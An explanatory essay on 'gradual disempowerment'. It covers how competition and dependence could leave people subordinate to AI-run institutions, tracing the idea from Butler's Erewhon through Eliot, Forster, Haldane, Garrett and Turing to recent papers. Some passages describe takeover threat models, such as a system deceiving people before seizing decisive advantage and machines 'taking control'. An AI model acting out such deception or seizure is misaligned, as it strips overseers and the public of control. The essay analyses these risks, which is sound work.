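# Could slow machine progress leave humanity subordinate, and would we see it coming?

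## What does it mean for slow machine progress to leave humanity subordinate?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's power over their own societies through many small steps, without a coordinated takeover by machines. The English writer Samuel Butler proposed the idea in an 1863 letter to a newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, and the mathematician Alan Turing returned to it in the early 1950s. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI) and argue that ordinary competition between firms and between states could drive this process to completion.

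An imaginary country illustrates how such a process might end. Elections take place on schedule, crime is low, the trains run, and most of the treasury's revenue comes from taxes on automated firms. A party wins office on a promise to reopen the regional hospitals. When the new health minister gives the order, the ministry's planning system forecasts that the money would have to come out of grid maintenance, causing blackouts by winter. No official left in the ministry can redo the calculation. The minister asks for a second opinion from another system, which matches the first, but insists on going ahead. Within the hour, the systems that manage the pension funds, under standing instructions to avoid risk, sell the country's bonds. Borrowing becomes too expensive for the budget, and the cabinet drops the plan, even though no machine has refused an order.

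Kulveit and colleagues describe a state much like this one, where people are sovereign in name and still vote, but neither they nor even their politicians control the important decisions. They write that this can happen while each AI system meets its own local specification, so an inspector who tested every machine in the imaginary country for obedience would find no fault. Human bond traders have also forced governments to retreat, but they fall ill, pay taxes and vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed roughly in line with people's wishes largely because they needed people to run them.

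### Influence, delegation, dependence, subordination

*Human influence* is people's collective power to steer their economy, state and culture. It differs from control over machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and criticizes most writing on "loss of control" for using the phrase to mean only that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Under the paper's definition, disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no machine gains it. People might also keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

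Chin and colleagues add that control always means control by someone in particular, at a particular level. A hospital can lose control of its staff rota while the country keeps control of health policy. The word "together" in the definition matters for the same reason. If a dozen owners ran everything through obedient machines, human influence would have fallen a long way, yet those dozen could still overrule the machines. That would be tyranny by people, which would need different remedies from subordination to machines.

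*Delegation* means handing a task or a decision to a machine, whether or not the person can take it back. A household that buys a washing machine has delegated the laundry. If the machine breaks, the only consequence is that someone spends an afternoon washing clothes by hand.

*Dependence* begins when stopping the machines would cause people more hardship than they are able or willing to bear. A patient may be unable to live without a pacemaker, but the pacemaker does not control how the patient lives, and a doctor can reprogram it. Because the definition includes "willing", it also covers a modern city's reliance on electricity. Cities once did without it, and a modern city could in principle try, but its residents would not put up with the result. Butler wrote that if people cannot destroy their machines, their servitude has already begun. By the definitions here, that inability shows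 dependence, and showing servitude takes a further argument.

*Subordination* is the state in which machines, or institutions run by them, decide what happens to people and people cannot overrule them. It could be temporary. For example, a country at war might hand rationing and conscription to an automated system under an emergency law that bars all appeals until the war ends. Its citizens would be subordinate during the war, but they would regain control over these decisions if the law then expired and the old offices still had staff who knew the work.

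The *point of no return* is the moment after which people can no longer realistically restore their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only after this point. Delegation, dependence or a finite interruption of control does not qualify while people still have a workable way to regain their influence. A population could be permanently disempowered in this sense and still be large and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues likewise distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share in decisions shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

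Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or recover it. H measures a society's influence at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. Nobody has a calibrated scale for H, so the following figures are only illustrative. A country with H at 0.2 and Q at 0.9 has lost most of its influence but will probably recover it, while one with H at 0.8 and Q at 0.1 still looks free but will probably lose that freedom permanently.

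The second country is the more worrying, and its situation is plausible. The last engineers able to run a power grid by hand might retire while the software still obeys every command. If nobody could later train replacements, the point of no return would have passed before anyone was subordinate. A low Q is still only a forecast, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that it does not establish that the loss has happened.

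### Two things that can be gradual

"Gradual" can describe the growth of machine ability or the loss of human influence. Writers often don't say which they mean, and the two can happen at very different speeds.

People may lose influence slowly even if AI's abilities grow quickly. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that this is roughly the present situation. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have reached the public with more abilities than people know how to use, but they are still far from reliable. Skorburg thinks this gap between ability and reliability protects against a sudden takeover for now. It also means that most ways of making AI reliable involve reorganizing human work around the machines, which worries Skorburg more than the prospect of a rebellion.

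In the essay, the driverless-taxi company Waymo is a contrasting case, where reliability came first. Waymo worked for over a decade before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it started in marked zones of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and on a grid and the sun was predictable. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Rebuilding offices, contracts and procedures so that less reliable software can work in them could plausibly also take over a decade, however quickly the software improves.

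Slow machine progress can also lead to a sudden loss of human control. A benefits office's software might get slightly better every year for fifteen years while clerks go on checking each case. If a budget crisis then leads the government to dismiss the clerks in one summer, applicants lose the only people who could hear them out, even though the software hasn't changed since the spring.

Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model with a similar pattern, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so someone watching wages in the early years would conclude that all was well. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow build-up that ends abruptly. Small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse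 from which it cannot recover. The country with the hospitals differs from that society because it never breaks down.

Butler seems to have imagined that machines would improve slowly and that people would lose influence slowly. The modern thesis requires only that people lose influence in small steps, while machine ability could grow at almost any speed. So a forecast of what machines will be able to do in five years is a poor guide to how much influence people will have by then.

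### The thesis in four claims

Stated so that each part can fail separately, the thesis is this:

1. Improvements in machine ability accumulate, and nobody knows of a ceiling.
2. Each step moves some influence from people to machines.
3. The sum of these steps becomes irreversible.
4. People do not notice, or do not act, in time.

The firmest defenders of the first claim tend to expect a sudden catastrophe. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that progress does not stop at human level, and cite the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. One game is weak evidence that AI will surpass people at work such as running a ministry. However, Chin and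 colleagues hold that people can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below superintelligence (ability well beyond any human's), so the other three claims could still hold if AI progress turned out to have a ceiling.

The second claim is too strong as worded. A translation program that lets a farmer read a draft law in her own language, for example, adds to human influence. The thesis requires that the losses outweigh such gains over time, and a list of tasks that machines have taken over cannot show this. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, rules and authority behind them. They add that this ability could erode, because transfers that may each be reasonable can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions.

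The third claim, that the loss of influence is irreversible, needs the most proof. Harm can be severe and long-lasting without being irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The same reasoning applies to lost influence, so anyone who makes the third claim has to explain why each way of regaining it would remain unavailable.

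The fourth claim joins two different failures. In one, people miss the change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how this might happen in armed forces, with human control shrinking so subtly that nobody detects it before commanders have ceded their authority. In the other, people see what is happening and cannot stop it, like the minister with the hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise the second failure. They argue that if the public tried to protect its economic power through the state, it would find firms using their growing wealth to influence the same state. The *lead time*, the interval between a recognisable warning and the point of no return, is what matters for both failures.

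Critics have objected most strongly to this part of the argument. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over technology. Jedlička expects major social conflict, some of it set off by the mere anticipation of advanced AI. If that is right, the fourth claim is doubtful and the third is weaker too, since people who resist early may preserve ways of reversing the change that a passive society would lose. But those who resist could still lose, so the objection only makes the outcome less certain.

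This gradual process differs from a sudden takeover, the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe. In a takeover, one system, or a group acting together, becomes far more capable than people in a short time, perhaps deceives them for a while, and then seizes a decisive advantage. The danger comes from that system's aims, and the natural remedy is to give it better ones or keep it contained. In the gradual case every system may be honest and obedient, which is why Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. The two dangers could also occur together, since a country that has already automated its grid and its army would have less left with which to resist a hostile system.

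### From ages to decades

Estimates of how long the process would take have shrunk greatly. In his 1863 letter, Butler wrote only that people would find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages". Since he compared machines with extinct saurians and the descent of species, he presumably had thousands or tens of thousands of years in mind. In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing compared the prospect with the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humanity, which people expect to take several million years if it happens at all. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

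Current writers give timescales in years. Bensinger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next twenty years at 10%. Kulveit and colleagues say only that decision-makers will "soon" face pressure to reduce human involvement. In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that researchers think now is the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment.

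These figures are for different events. Butler was dating when machines would be supreme, and Turing when they might surpass people in intelligence. Bensinger and colleagues are dating an ability, and Hinton an extinction. None of them dates when humans would irreversibly lose influence. Ability and influence can change at different speeds, so a date for one cannot simply be used as a date for the other.

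The shorter timescale also affects the fourth claim, in two opposite ways. Legislatures and courts would have to respond to a twenty-year decline within a few terms of office, whereas over Turing's thousand years some thirty generations would each have had a chance to correct the mistakes of the last. But most adults alive at the end of a twenty-year decline would remember how much say they had at the start, while no one would live through all of a thousand-year decline.

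## What did Samuel Butler argue in 1863 and 1872?

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) took a degree at Cambridge, refused to become a clergyman, and in 1859 sailed for New Zealand, where he ran a sheep station about ninety miles from Christchurch. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out, and in December 1862 he defended it in an anonymous newspaper dialogue. A copy reached Darwin, who thought it so clear and accurate that he tried to get an English editor to reprint it. On 13 June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch printed Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius".

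Both pieces are in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection. In the dialogue, Darwin's defender says that anyone who grants competition and small inherited variations must accept the conclusion, unless he can show a limit to how far variation will go. Butler later applied the same argument to machines. He wasn't the first to compare them with species. The American botanist Asa Gray, reviewing Darwin in 1860, had imagined boats that could breed, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines. Gray used the comparison to explain natural selection, not to ask, as Butler did, what would become of people.

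Butler expanded his 1863 letter for a London journal in 1865, and again as "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In it, an English traveller finds a hidden country that has given up machinery, and translates the treatise that persuaded it to do so. Butler wrote the 1863 letter under a pseudonym, but he attributed the 1872 argument to an invented philosopher, whose translator sometimes admits that he can't follow it.

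### From the lever to the steamship

Butler first argued that machines change much faster than living things. His letter traces machinery from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, and contrasts this with the slow change of plants and animals. The Erewhonian philosopher compares twenty million years of conscious life with the progress of machines in the last thousand. He doesn't fear any existing machine, but he fears how fast machines are turning into something else. He doubts that people will improve as quickly, though he allows that children might one day learn calculus from their nurses.

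This is true of the nineteenth century, since machines changed greatly within one working life and human bodies did not. It is weaker as a forecast, because progress can start fast and later level off, and the philosopher's only reason for expecting it to continue is that he sees no limit to it.

Butler's second premise is that "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection did for animals. People keep the designs that serve them and drop the rest, so small improvements add up, as they did between the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and the pocket watch. His example of a vestigial organ in a machine was the little bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table. He added that such remnants are rarer in machines than in animals because people select more promptly than nature does.

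This premise is close to literally true, but it creates a difficulty for him. If people choose which machines survive, machines ought to become ever more useful to people. The philosopher raises the objection himself, saying that a machine goes extinct when it stops serving, so machines must always remain people's inferiors. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and gives two arguments for this.

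Butler argued that people do the struggling for machines, which can't struggle against each other as animals do. A man who neglects machinery, or keeps using inferior machines, falls behind his competitors, which will make him uncomfortable and may kill him. Competition therefore limits his choice of machines, much as it limits the prices a shopkeeper can set. Writers on AI have since developed this point into much fuller arguments about selection.

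The philosopher's other argument is that people need machines to survive. If they lost every tool, down to knives and clothes, and the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. The philosopher's remarks on steam are more persuasive. Steam had allowed the population to grow, so giving it up would be like suddenly doubling the population with no extra food, and would not return the country to its earlier state. This argument doesn't require comparing machines to animals. A society grows to the size its machines can support, which makes giving them up harder.

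Neither argument shows that anyone has acquired a master. The philosopher comes closest when he describes a railway driver who can apparently stop the engine at any moment. In practice, the driver depends on his employers for food and warmth, so he stops only where other people have told him to or when something blocks the line. The philosopher then asks whether the people "who drive the driver" are any freer, but the translator omits the answer as too obscure. The driver is in much the same position as the minister with the hospitals. But his masters are the people who run the railway company, so the passage shows only that a person can operate the controls and still have little influence.

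The philosopher's opponents accept that the change will be gradual and find this comforting. They think people will slip into bondage so slowly that nobody's pride will suffer, and that machines and people will never want things different enough to cause a fight. They also expect domesticated humans to live well. The philosopher replies that he has nothing in common with people who can argue this way.

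A third premise is that the crudeness of present machines doesn't rule out conscious machines later. An observer of the early Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have called it impossible for consciousness to arise there, but it did. A mollusc has little consciousness, and its distant relatives have a great deal. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that this reasoning denies the uniformity of nature over time, on which scientific method rests. That seems too harsh, because the philosopher needs to assume only that matter, under unchanging laws, can form arrangements that no observer foresaw, as Darwin's theory describes. But the philosopher's argument rules nothing out and would work equally well for conscious rivers, so although it removes one reason for confidence, it gives no reason for alarm.

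Much of the treatise tries to show that machines might become conscious. One of its examples is a potato in a dark cellar, whose "low cunning" sends its shoots towards the light. Atmore finds the reasoning weak and thinks the potato is a deliberate reduction to absurdity. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this reasoning, because machines could subordinate people without being conscious. In the 1863 letter, machines rise through a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that does for them what intellect did for people. A steam engine's governor, which keeps the engine's speed steady, already had a little of that power.

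### The bee and the red clover

In 1863 Butler thought the machines' need for people would limit how bad things could get. He expected people to go on building, fuelling and repairing machines, and he compared this dependence to people's dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except man died, and no food could come from abroad, the loss of human life would be terrible. He thought machines would be at least as badly off if humanity died out. So even supreme machines would have to keep people alive and in working order, and would probably treat them kindly.

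This dependence limits what machine supremacy could look like but doesn't prevent it, since machines could rule people they depend on, as farmers control the sheep they depend on. Butler was inconsistent about how long the limit would last. He wrote that the birth of machines would "remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people had every interest in developing them. If they did, the reason for expecting kindness from machines would disappear.

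By 1872 Butler had an answer to the claim that machines can never be a form of life because they have no reproductive system. The philosopher grants that nobody will ever see two steam engines marry and have young. But red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. Another objection is that machines don't produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The philosopher answers that a butterfly lays an egg, not a butterfly, and that most ants and bees never breed.

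His last and best answer is that people wrongly think of a complicated machine as one thing, when it is really "a city or society". Each part of a steam engine is made by machines that specialise in that part, and assembling them is a further department of the same system. *Babbage Meets Darwin* singles this out as an exploration of collective reproduction, in which a mixed group of machines can multiply although none of them can copy itself.

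Butler's comparison to a city describes well how industry makes machines, and it needs no support from biology. His comparison to clover proves less. A bee can't decide to leave the clover unfertilised, whereas the owners of an engine works can close it. Calling them part of a reproductive system renames their role without reducing their power. Competition does reduce it, because an owner who closes one works loses the trade to a rival. People would have to act together to use this power, and Butler has the Erewhonians do so.

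### The signs and the test

Butler thought readers could already see the change happening. In the 1863 letter he wrote that every day more men were becoming slaves to the machines they tended, and more were giving their whole lives to improving them. The Erewhonian philosopher adds the colliers, coal merchants and crews of coal trains and ships, and suggests, without giving figures, that more people may already be looking after machinery than looking after people.

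Butler is most alarmed that engines take their own fuel. A spade or a plough is powered by a man or a horse, which has to eat, but a steam engine burns coal directly, so he says such machines have "stomachs of their own". He also points to engines that oil themselves, and to the railway whistle, by which one engine warns another through the ears of the second engine's driver. He suggests that machines will one day not need a driver to hear for them.

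The number of people tending machines is a poor indicator of subordination. Nurses tend patients without being ruled by them, and a stoker who tended a boiler took orders from the company. If machines replaced every collier in a mine, Butler would count fewer slaves, even though the colliers would have lost whatever influence their labour gave them. The fuel an engine burns is a better indicator, because it measures work that people no longer do with their bodies. That removes one reason to keep workers fed, although in 1872 miners still had to dig the coal.

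Butler ends his 1863 letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, without exception, and a return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he argues, that would prove that "the mischief is already done" and that people have accepted their bondage.

Butler's test wrongly treats dependence as servitude, and every human society would have failed it. His own writing supports the second point. In *Erewhon*, people without tools or clothes die within weeks, and in an 1865 article he wrote that for millions of years no race of men had lived without mechanical appliances. Hunters with stone knives would fail the test just as a Victorian city would, so it can't show that anything is getting worse.

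The version in *Erewhon* is more useful because it replaces a yes-or-no test with a quantity that can rise or fall. The philosopher admits that people can't destroy all their machines, and asks instead how many they could do without. He warns that rebelling now would cause enormous suffering, and that rebelling later would be worse. One could ask how much harm a country would suffer if it gave up the last fifty years of its inventions, and whether that harm would be greater than it was a generation ago. Nobody in 1872 could have worked this out, but it can be answered in principle.

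### Two hundred and seventy-one years

The philosopher asks his country to destroy the last three hundred years of mechanical improvements, though he would have preferred five hundred. The parties then argue for several years over whether to keep a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing washed linen, that is popular with washerwomen. They settle on a cutoff of 271 years, which is just long enough to include the mangle among the machines to be destroyed.

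A civil war follows that lasts for many years and is said to halve the population. The anti-machinists win, stamp out all opposition, wreck the more complicated machines, and burn the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. When the traveller arrives, some five hundred years after the revolution, the surviving machines are in museums, and his pocket watch horrifies everyone who sees it.

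In the one case Butler worked through, people do take back what they have delegated, but they lose half their population in a civil war. They also have two advantages that few real countries would have. Mountains keep other nations out of Erewhon, so no industrial neighbour can invade while it smashes its engines. The anti-machinists are also willing to use machines to win the war. On the advice of their professors, they adopt every known improvement in weaponry, and several new weapons appear during the fighting. A party that had refused machines from the start would probably have lost.

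Erewhon's isolation ends with the traveller, who, as Atmore recounts, returns to England and tries to raise money to convert the Erewhonians to Christianity and ship them to Queensland's sugar plantations as indentured labourers. Butler was satirising missionaries and colonists, but the plan also suggests what might happen to a country that gives up its machines while others keep theirs.

The quarrel over the mangle may also be social commentary. Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, uses novels and magazines of the period to show that taking in laundry kept many poor people out of the workhouse. Gillott reads the ban both as a comment on the Poor Law of 1834, which pushed the poor into workhouses, and as a sign that Butler shared a eugenic vision. The eugenic reading rests mostly on parallels with other writers, and the only reason *Erewhon* gives for the ban is that the mangle was dangerous.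 Whatever Butler intended, giving up machines would have taken away some people's living long before it protected later generations.

### Machines as limbs

Two years after the first letter, Butler argued the opposite in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work"), published in The Press on 29 July 1865. He presents it as a dream brought on by a late glass of whisky, though he wrote in a letter that he had composed it with deliberation and "upon tea, not upon whiskey". He now thinks it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings and to expect their triumph, and he attributes that mistake to "a previous correspondent", meaning himself.

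On this view machines are limbs that people have added to their bodies. A man keeps his memory in his pocket-book, an umbrella is an organ he puts up when it rains, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. In *Erewhon*, the writer who gives the only serious reply to the philosopher holds the same theory. He calls the machine a supplementary limb and man a "machinate mammal".

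The reply seriously weakens the test of 1863. Nobody can live without lungs, yet nobody feels enslaved by them. If machines are limbs, being unable to give them up is no more sinister than needing lungs. The limb theory also allows for gains in human influence, which the first letter hardly mentions. Butler wrote in 1865 that his generation were children of the liberty and knowledge spread by the printing press.

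The view of machines as limbs is weakest for the train, because a limb goes where its owner wants and none of the five hundred passengers can steer. Ownership is another difficulty, which Butler treated as comedy. If machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor. The Erewhonian author classifies people by horse-power and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs, and in 1865 Butler called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. Humanity as a whole could grow more powerful in this way while most people had less and less say compared with the few who owned the most machines.

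The Erewhonian author's one serious fear is that machines will shelter the weak from competition until the human body withers and a man is "nothing but soul and mechanism". This relies on Victorian ideas about heredity, but people can lose an ability within a single lifetime if they stop practising it.

Atmore points out that both sides start from the difficulty of saying where the human being ends and the machinery begins. The philosopher himself says that a man looking at the moon must attach the telescope to his own identity. Calling an engine a limb or a rival doesn't change what it does. It matters whether the people attached to it can still direct it, and they could easily be able to direct the umbrella but not the railway.

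### Was Butler joking?

In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, about six weeks after *Erewhon* came out, Samuel Butler called his theory about machines "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun". He wrote that his target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the order of nature. He wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. In a second letter, of 30 May, he told Darwin that a new preface would make clear he had intended "no villainy by the machines". In that preface he denied any wish to mock Darwin and hinted at the real target without naming it.

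These statements deserve weight, but Butler had a reason to make them. Some reviewers had taken the chapters for an attack on Darwin, whom he revered, and he was anxious to correct them. He had also kept returning to the idea for nine years, which suggests that he didn't mean it only as a joke. In a 1901 preface, he described how the chapters came about and did not call their argument absurd. He added that the other view, of machines as limbs, had led him to a theory of heredity that he believed "quite sound", so if he held either view in earnest, it was probably that one.

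Scholars have not settled whether Butler shared the philosopher's views. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the philosopher's words as Butler's own thinking because the chapters grew out of his earlier articles, but that reading is hard to maintain when one of those articles argues the reverse. The novel also mocks the people who act on the philosopher's advice. In the next chapter the narrator remarks that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery", being too ready to sacrifice common sense to logic. In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, Allen (2023) calls Butler "a satirist captured by a serious thought". Allen is describing the later books on evolution, but the phrase also fits Butler's writing on machines, which seems to have started as a joke that he then couldn't leave alone.

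Butler's sincerity matters to a biographer, but much less to anyone who wants to know whether machines could come to rule people. Atmore, who takes the chapters seriously as philosophy, says that nothing very important depends on it. A valid argument is still valid if its author was joking. But Butler's account of the joke is useful because it suggests that the fault lies in the analogies.

### The argument without its analogies

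Some steps in Butler's argument fail without his comparison of machines to living things. Only that comparison gives his machines wants or interests, so nothing else supports his prediction that they would be kind masters, or the claim in *Erewhon* that they would make war on each other forever. His use of the word "supremacy" also depends on it. Machines improve faster than animals, and Butler concludes that they will rule, as if the two were species competing for the same ground.

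The comparison with natural selection partly holds. Atmore accuses Darwin of blurring the line between what breeders do and what nature does, and thinks Butler was making fun of this. Machine development is on the breeders' side of that line, since somebody always chooses which design to build next. Butler therefore needs competition between people to explain why they would keep choosing machines that weaken them all. He describes this competition in the passage about the man who falls behind, and his argument there doesn't depend on machines coming to life.

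Butler argued that people improve their machines quickly, that those who hold back lose to those who don't, and that populations grow until they can't live without the machines they have. A historian could check these claims about people without deciding whether an engine is alive. Together they make a good case that dependence on machines grows and becomes harder to reverse.

Butler's arguments of 1863 and 1872 don't show that machines would subordinate humanity, because no machine he knew of could decide what happens to people. A governor could hold a steam engine's speed steady, but the railway company still chose where the train went and set the fares.

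## How did later writers develop the idea, from George Eliot to Bill Joy?

The novelist George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), includes a chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race". Near its start, she describes a machine that the Bank of England used in the 1870s to weigh gold sovereigns one at a time and push the underweight ones aside, work that would otherwise have needed a clerk's judgment. A cheerful man called Trost and a gloomier narrator then argue about where such machines might lead.

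Like the Erewhonian author who answered Butler's philosopher, Trost holds that machines are extensions of the human body. He argues that they can't replace people, because people have to build them, feed them and read their dials. The narrator replies that Trost also believes machines need less tending as they improve. If so, they may one day need none, and may repair and copy themselves, whether an inventor plans this or nobody foresees it.

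Butler had worried that more and more people were tending machines, but Eliot's narrator worries that machines will need no one to tend them and that even skilled people will become unnecessary. He suggests that a machine that draws correct conclusions might improve until it also finds true premises. He also imagines a parliament of machines, in which one member's electrical discharge would alter the government's budget. A few inventors and calculators would hold on for a while, then wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines were doing. Eliot also dropped Butler's laborious case for conscious machines. Her narrator calls consciousness an "idle parasite" and expects machines to do better without it.

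The last step of Eliot's chapter is weak. In it, people decline because nothing calls on their energies, their children are feebler still, and natural selection removes them. Without that Victorian view of heredity, Eliot shows only that people might become unnecessary, and a retired factory owner who keeps the shares is unnecessary but still has power. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication and knew Darwin personally, so she could have reached the idea on her own. Her narrator disowns the idea, saying that such premises float about like germs and nobody really holds them.

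### A machine that nobody understands

Thirty years later, Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) described people who are content with their dependence. They live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. A Central Committee announces each change in how they live, but it is only giving way to pressures whose source nobody knows. The Machine's designers, long dead, left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only part of them, so the better someone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

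The Machine then begins to fail. The music develops gasping noises, the bathwater stinks, and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain to a committee, which promises to forward the complaints, and after a while they stop minding. When the beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the apparatus for mending things needs mending. Someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn the workings of the central power station in France. Finally everything stops, and the people underground die.

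Butler's philosopher feared that machines would become masters, but in Forster's "The Machine Stops" the harm comes when the machine people obey breaks down and nobody can repair it. Forster also shows how a society can waste the time it has to prevent a disaster. The warnings come early enough, but each defect is so small that people get used to it. Some time before the trouble starts, the authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface. Most people accept this as progress, although it removes their only way out.

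As a forecast, the story leaves out a good deal, including competition. There is only one Machine, so nobody can see a neighbouring country where the baths are still clean, and no firm gains by offering better ones. Forster also leaves some people alive on the surface, so humanity as a whole has not passed the point of no return, though everyone underground has.

### Nations that cannot afford to stop

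The biologist J. B. S. Haldane came to the subject after fighting in the First World War. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1923, he recalled a 1915 battle in which the masses of smoke were so much more conspicuous than the men that the men might have been the smoke's servants. He asked whether science would destroy humanity, or whether Butler's vision, which he called "even more horrible", was correct and people would become parasites of their machines.

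Haldane never settled the question, but he explained why nobody was likely to stop research. He thought a universal protest could still have stopped it in 1923. However, capitalists would protect scientists because their work was profitable, rival nations would not give up the advantages of research even if war became rare, and a Labour government would probably fund it too. Haldane was applying to countries what Butler had said about a man who falls behind his competitors.

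Haldane also noticed an effect that weakens Butler's argument. As industries became more closely linked, a stoppage in one would paralyse a dozen others, and Haldane thought capitalists might hand some key industries over to their workers to prevent strikes. Dependence on machines could therefore increase ordinary people's influence, as long as the machines still depended on those people. Workers would lose this bargaining power if machines could tend themselves, as Eliot imagined.

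The American journalist Garet Garrett (1926) worked out the economics in *Ouroboros; or, the Mechanical Extension of Mankind*. He starts from the fact that machines make things cheaply only in large quantities. Suppose a million people will pay fifty dollars for a watch. Once they all have one, the factory must either stand idle, which raises its costs, or find a way to sell watches at ten dollars to twenty million people. Then it has to do the same at two dollars, and when everyone in the country has a watch, it has to sell abroad.

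In Garrett's account, the factory towns also outgrow the local food supply, so the country must export to eat. This makes competitive pressure much harsher than in Butler, because a nation that holds back may lose its food as well as its profits. Garrett reports that in February 1925 a journalist warned Italy's finance minister that the country could compete only by accepting the lowest standard of living. The minister was sure Italians would accept it, "because they will do anything sooner than starve."

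Garrett wrote that people would no longer dare to destroy the machine even if they could, and guessed that half of humanity would die within a week if all machines vanished. He noted that Britain had once controlled industry through its monopoly, but that nobody controlled it now. He wrote of the force that man had set in motion, "Its pulsations he controls; its consequences so far have controlled him." This is an early description of how people could command every machine and still lose their influence.

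But Garrett's own history makes the loss look less final. After 1870, a flood of cheap steel and new factories drove prices down for a quarter century. Financiers then grouped firms into large corporations and slowed production, and the panics became occasional. Garrett doubted this could work again, since governments now wanted factories for war. He also assumed land could yield only so much food, and twentieth-century farming proved him wrong.

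### Turing's two broadcasts

Alan Turing shifted the argument from usefulness and need to intelligence. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the BBC talk of 15 May 1951 in which he compared machines with pigs and rats, he allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even then, he said, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. The danger he described is partly a loss of rank, which could happen while people were still able to turn the machines off.

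Turing (1951) went further in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Eliot's Trost had made much the same promise. Turing then predicted that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

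That "therefore" leaves out a step. In *Erewhon*, the machines gain power because people compete with each other and can't live without the machines. Turing's machines gain it by being cleverer, but he doesn't explain how cleverness leads to control, even though clever people often work for less clever ones.

Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads these statements as satire with a serious purpose, so Turing may not have meant them as a warning. On this reading, he was mocking intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep their power. Machines would surpass them, their work would be seen as mechanical, and they would become ordinary people. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writing in every year from 1947 to 1951, and concludes that Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible. Turing hoped that individuals, rather than corporations or states, would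 bring up learning machines like children, and that this would spread power more widely.

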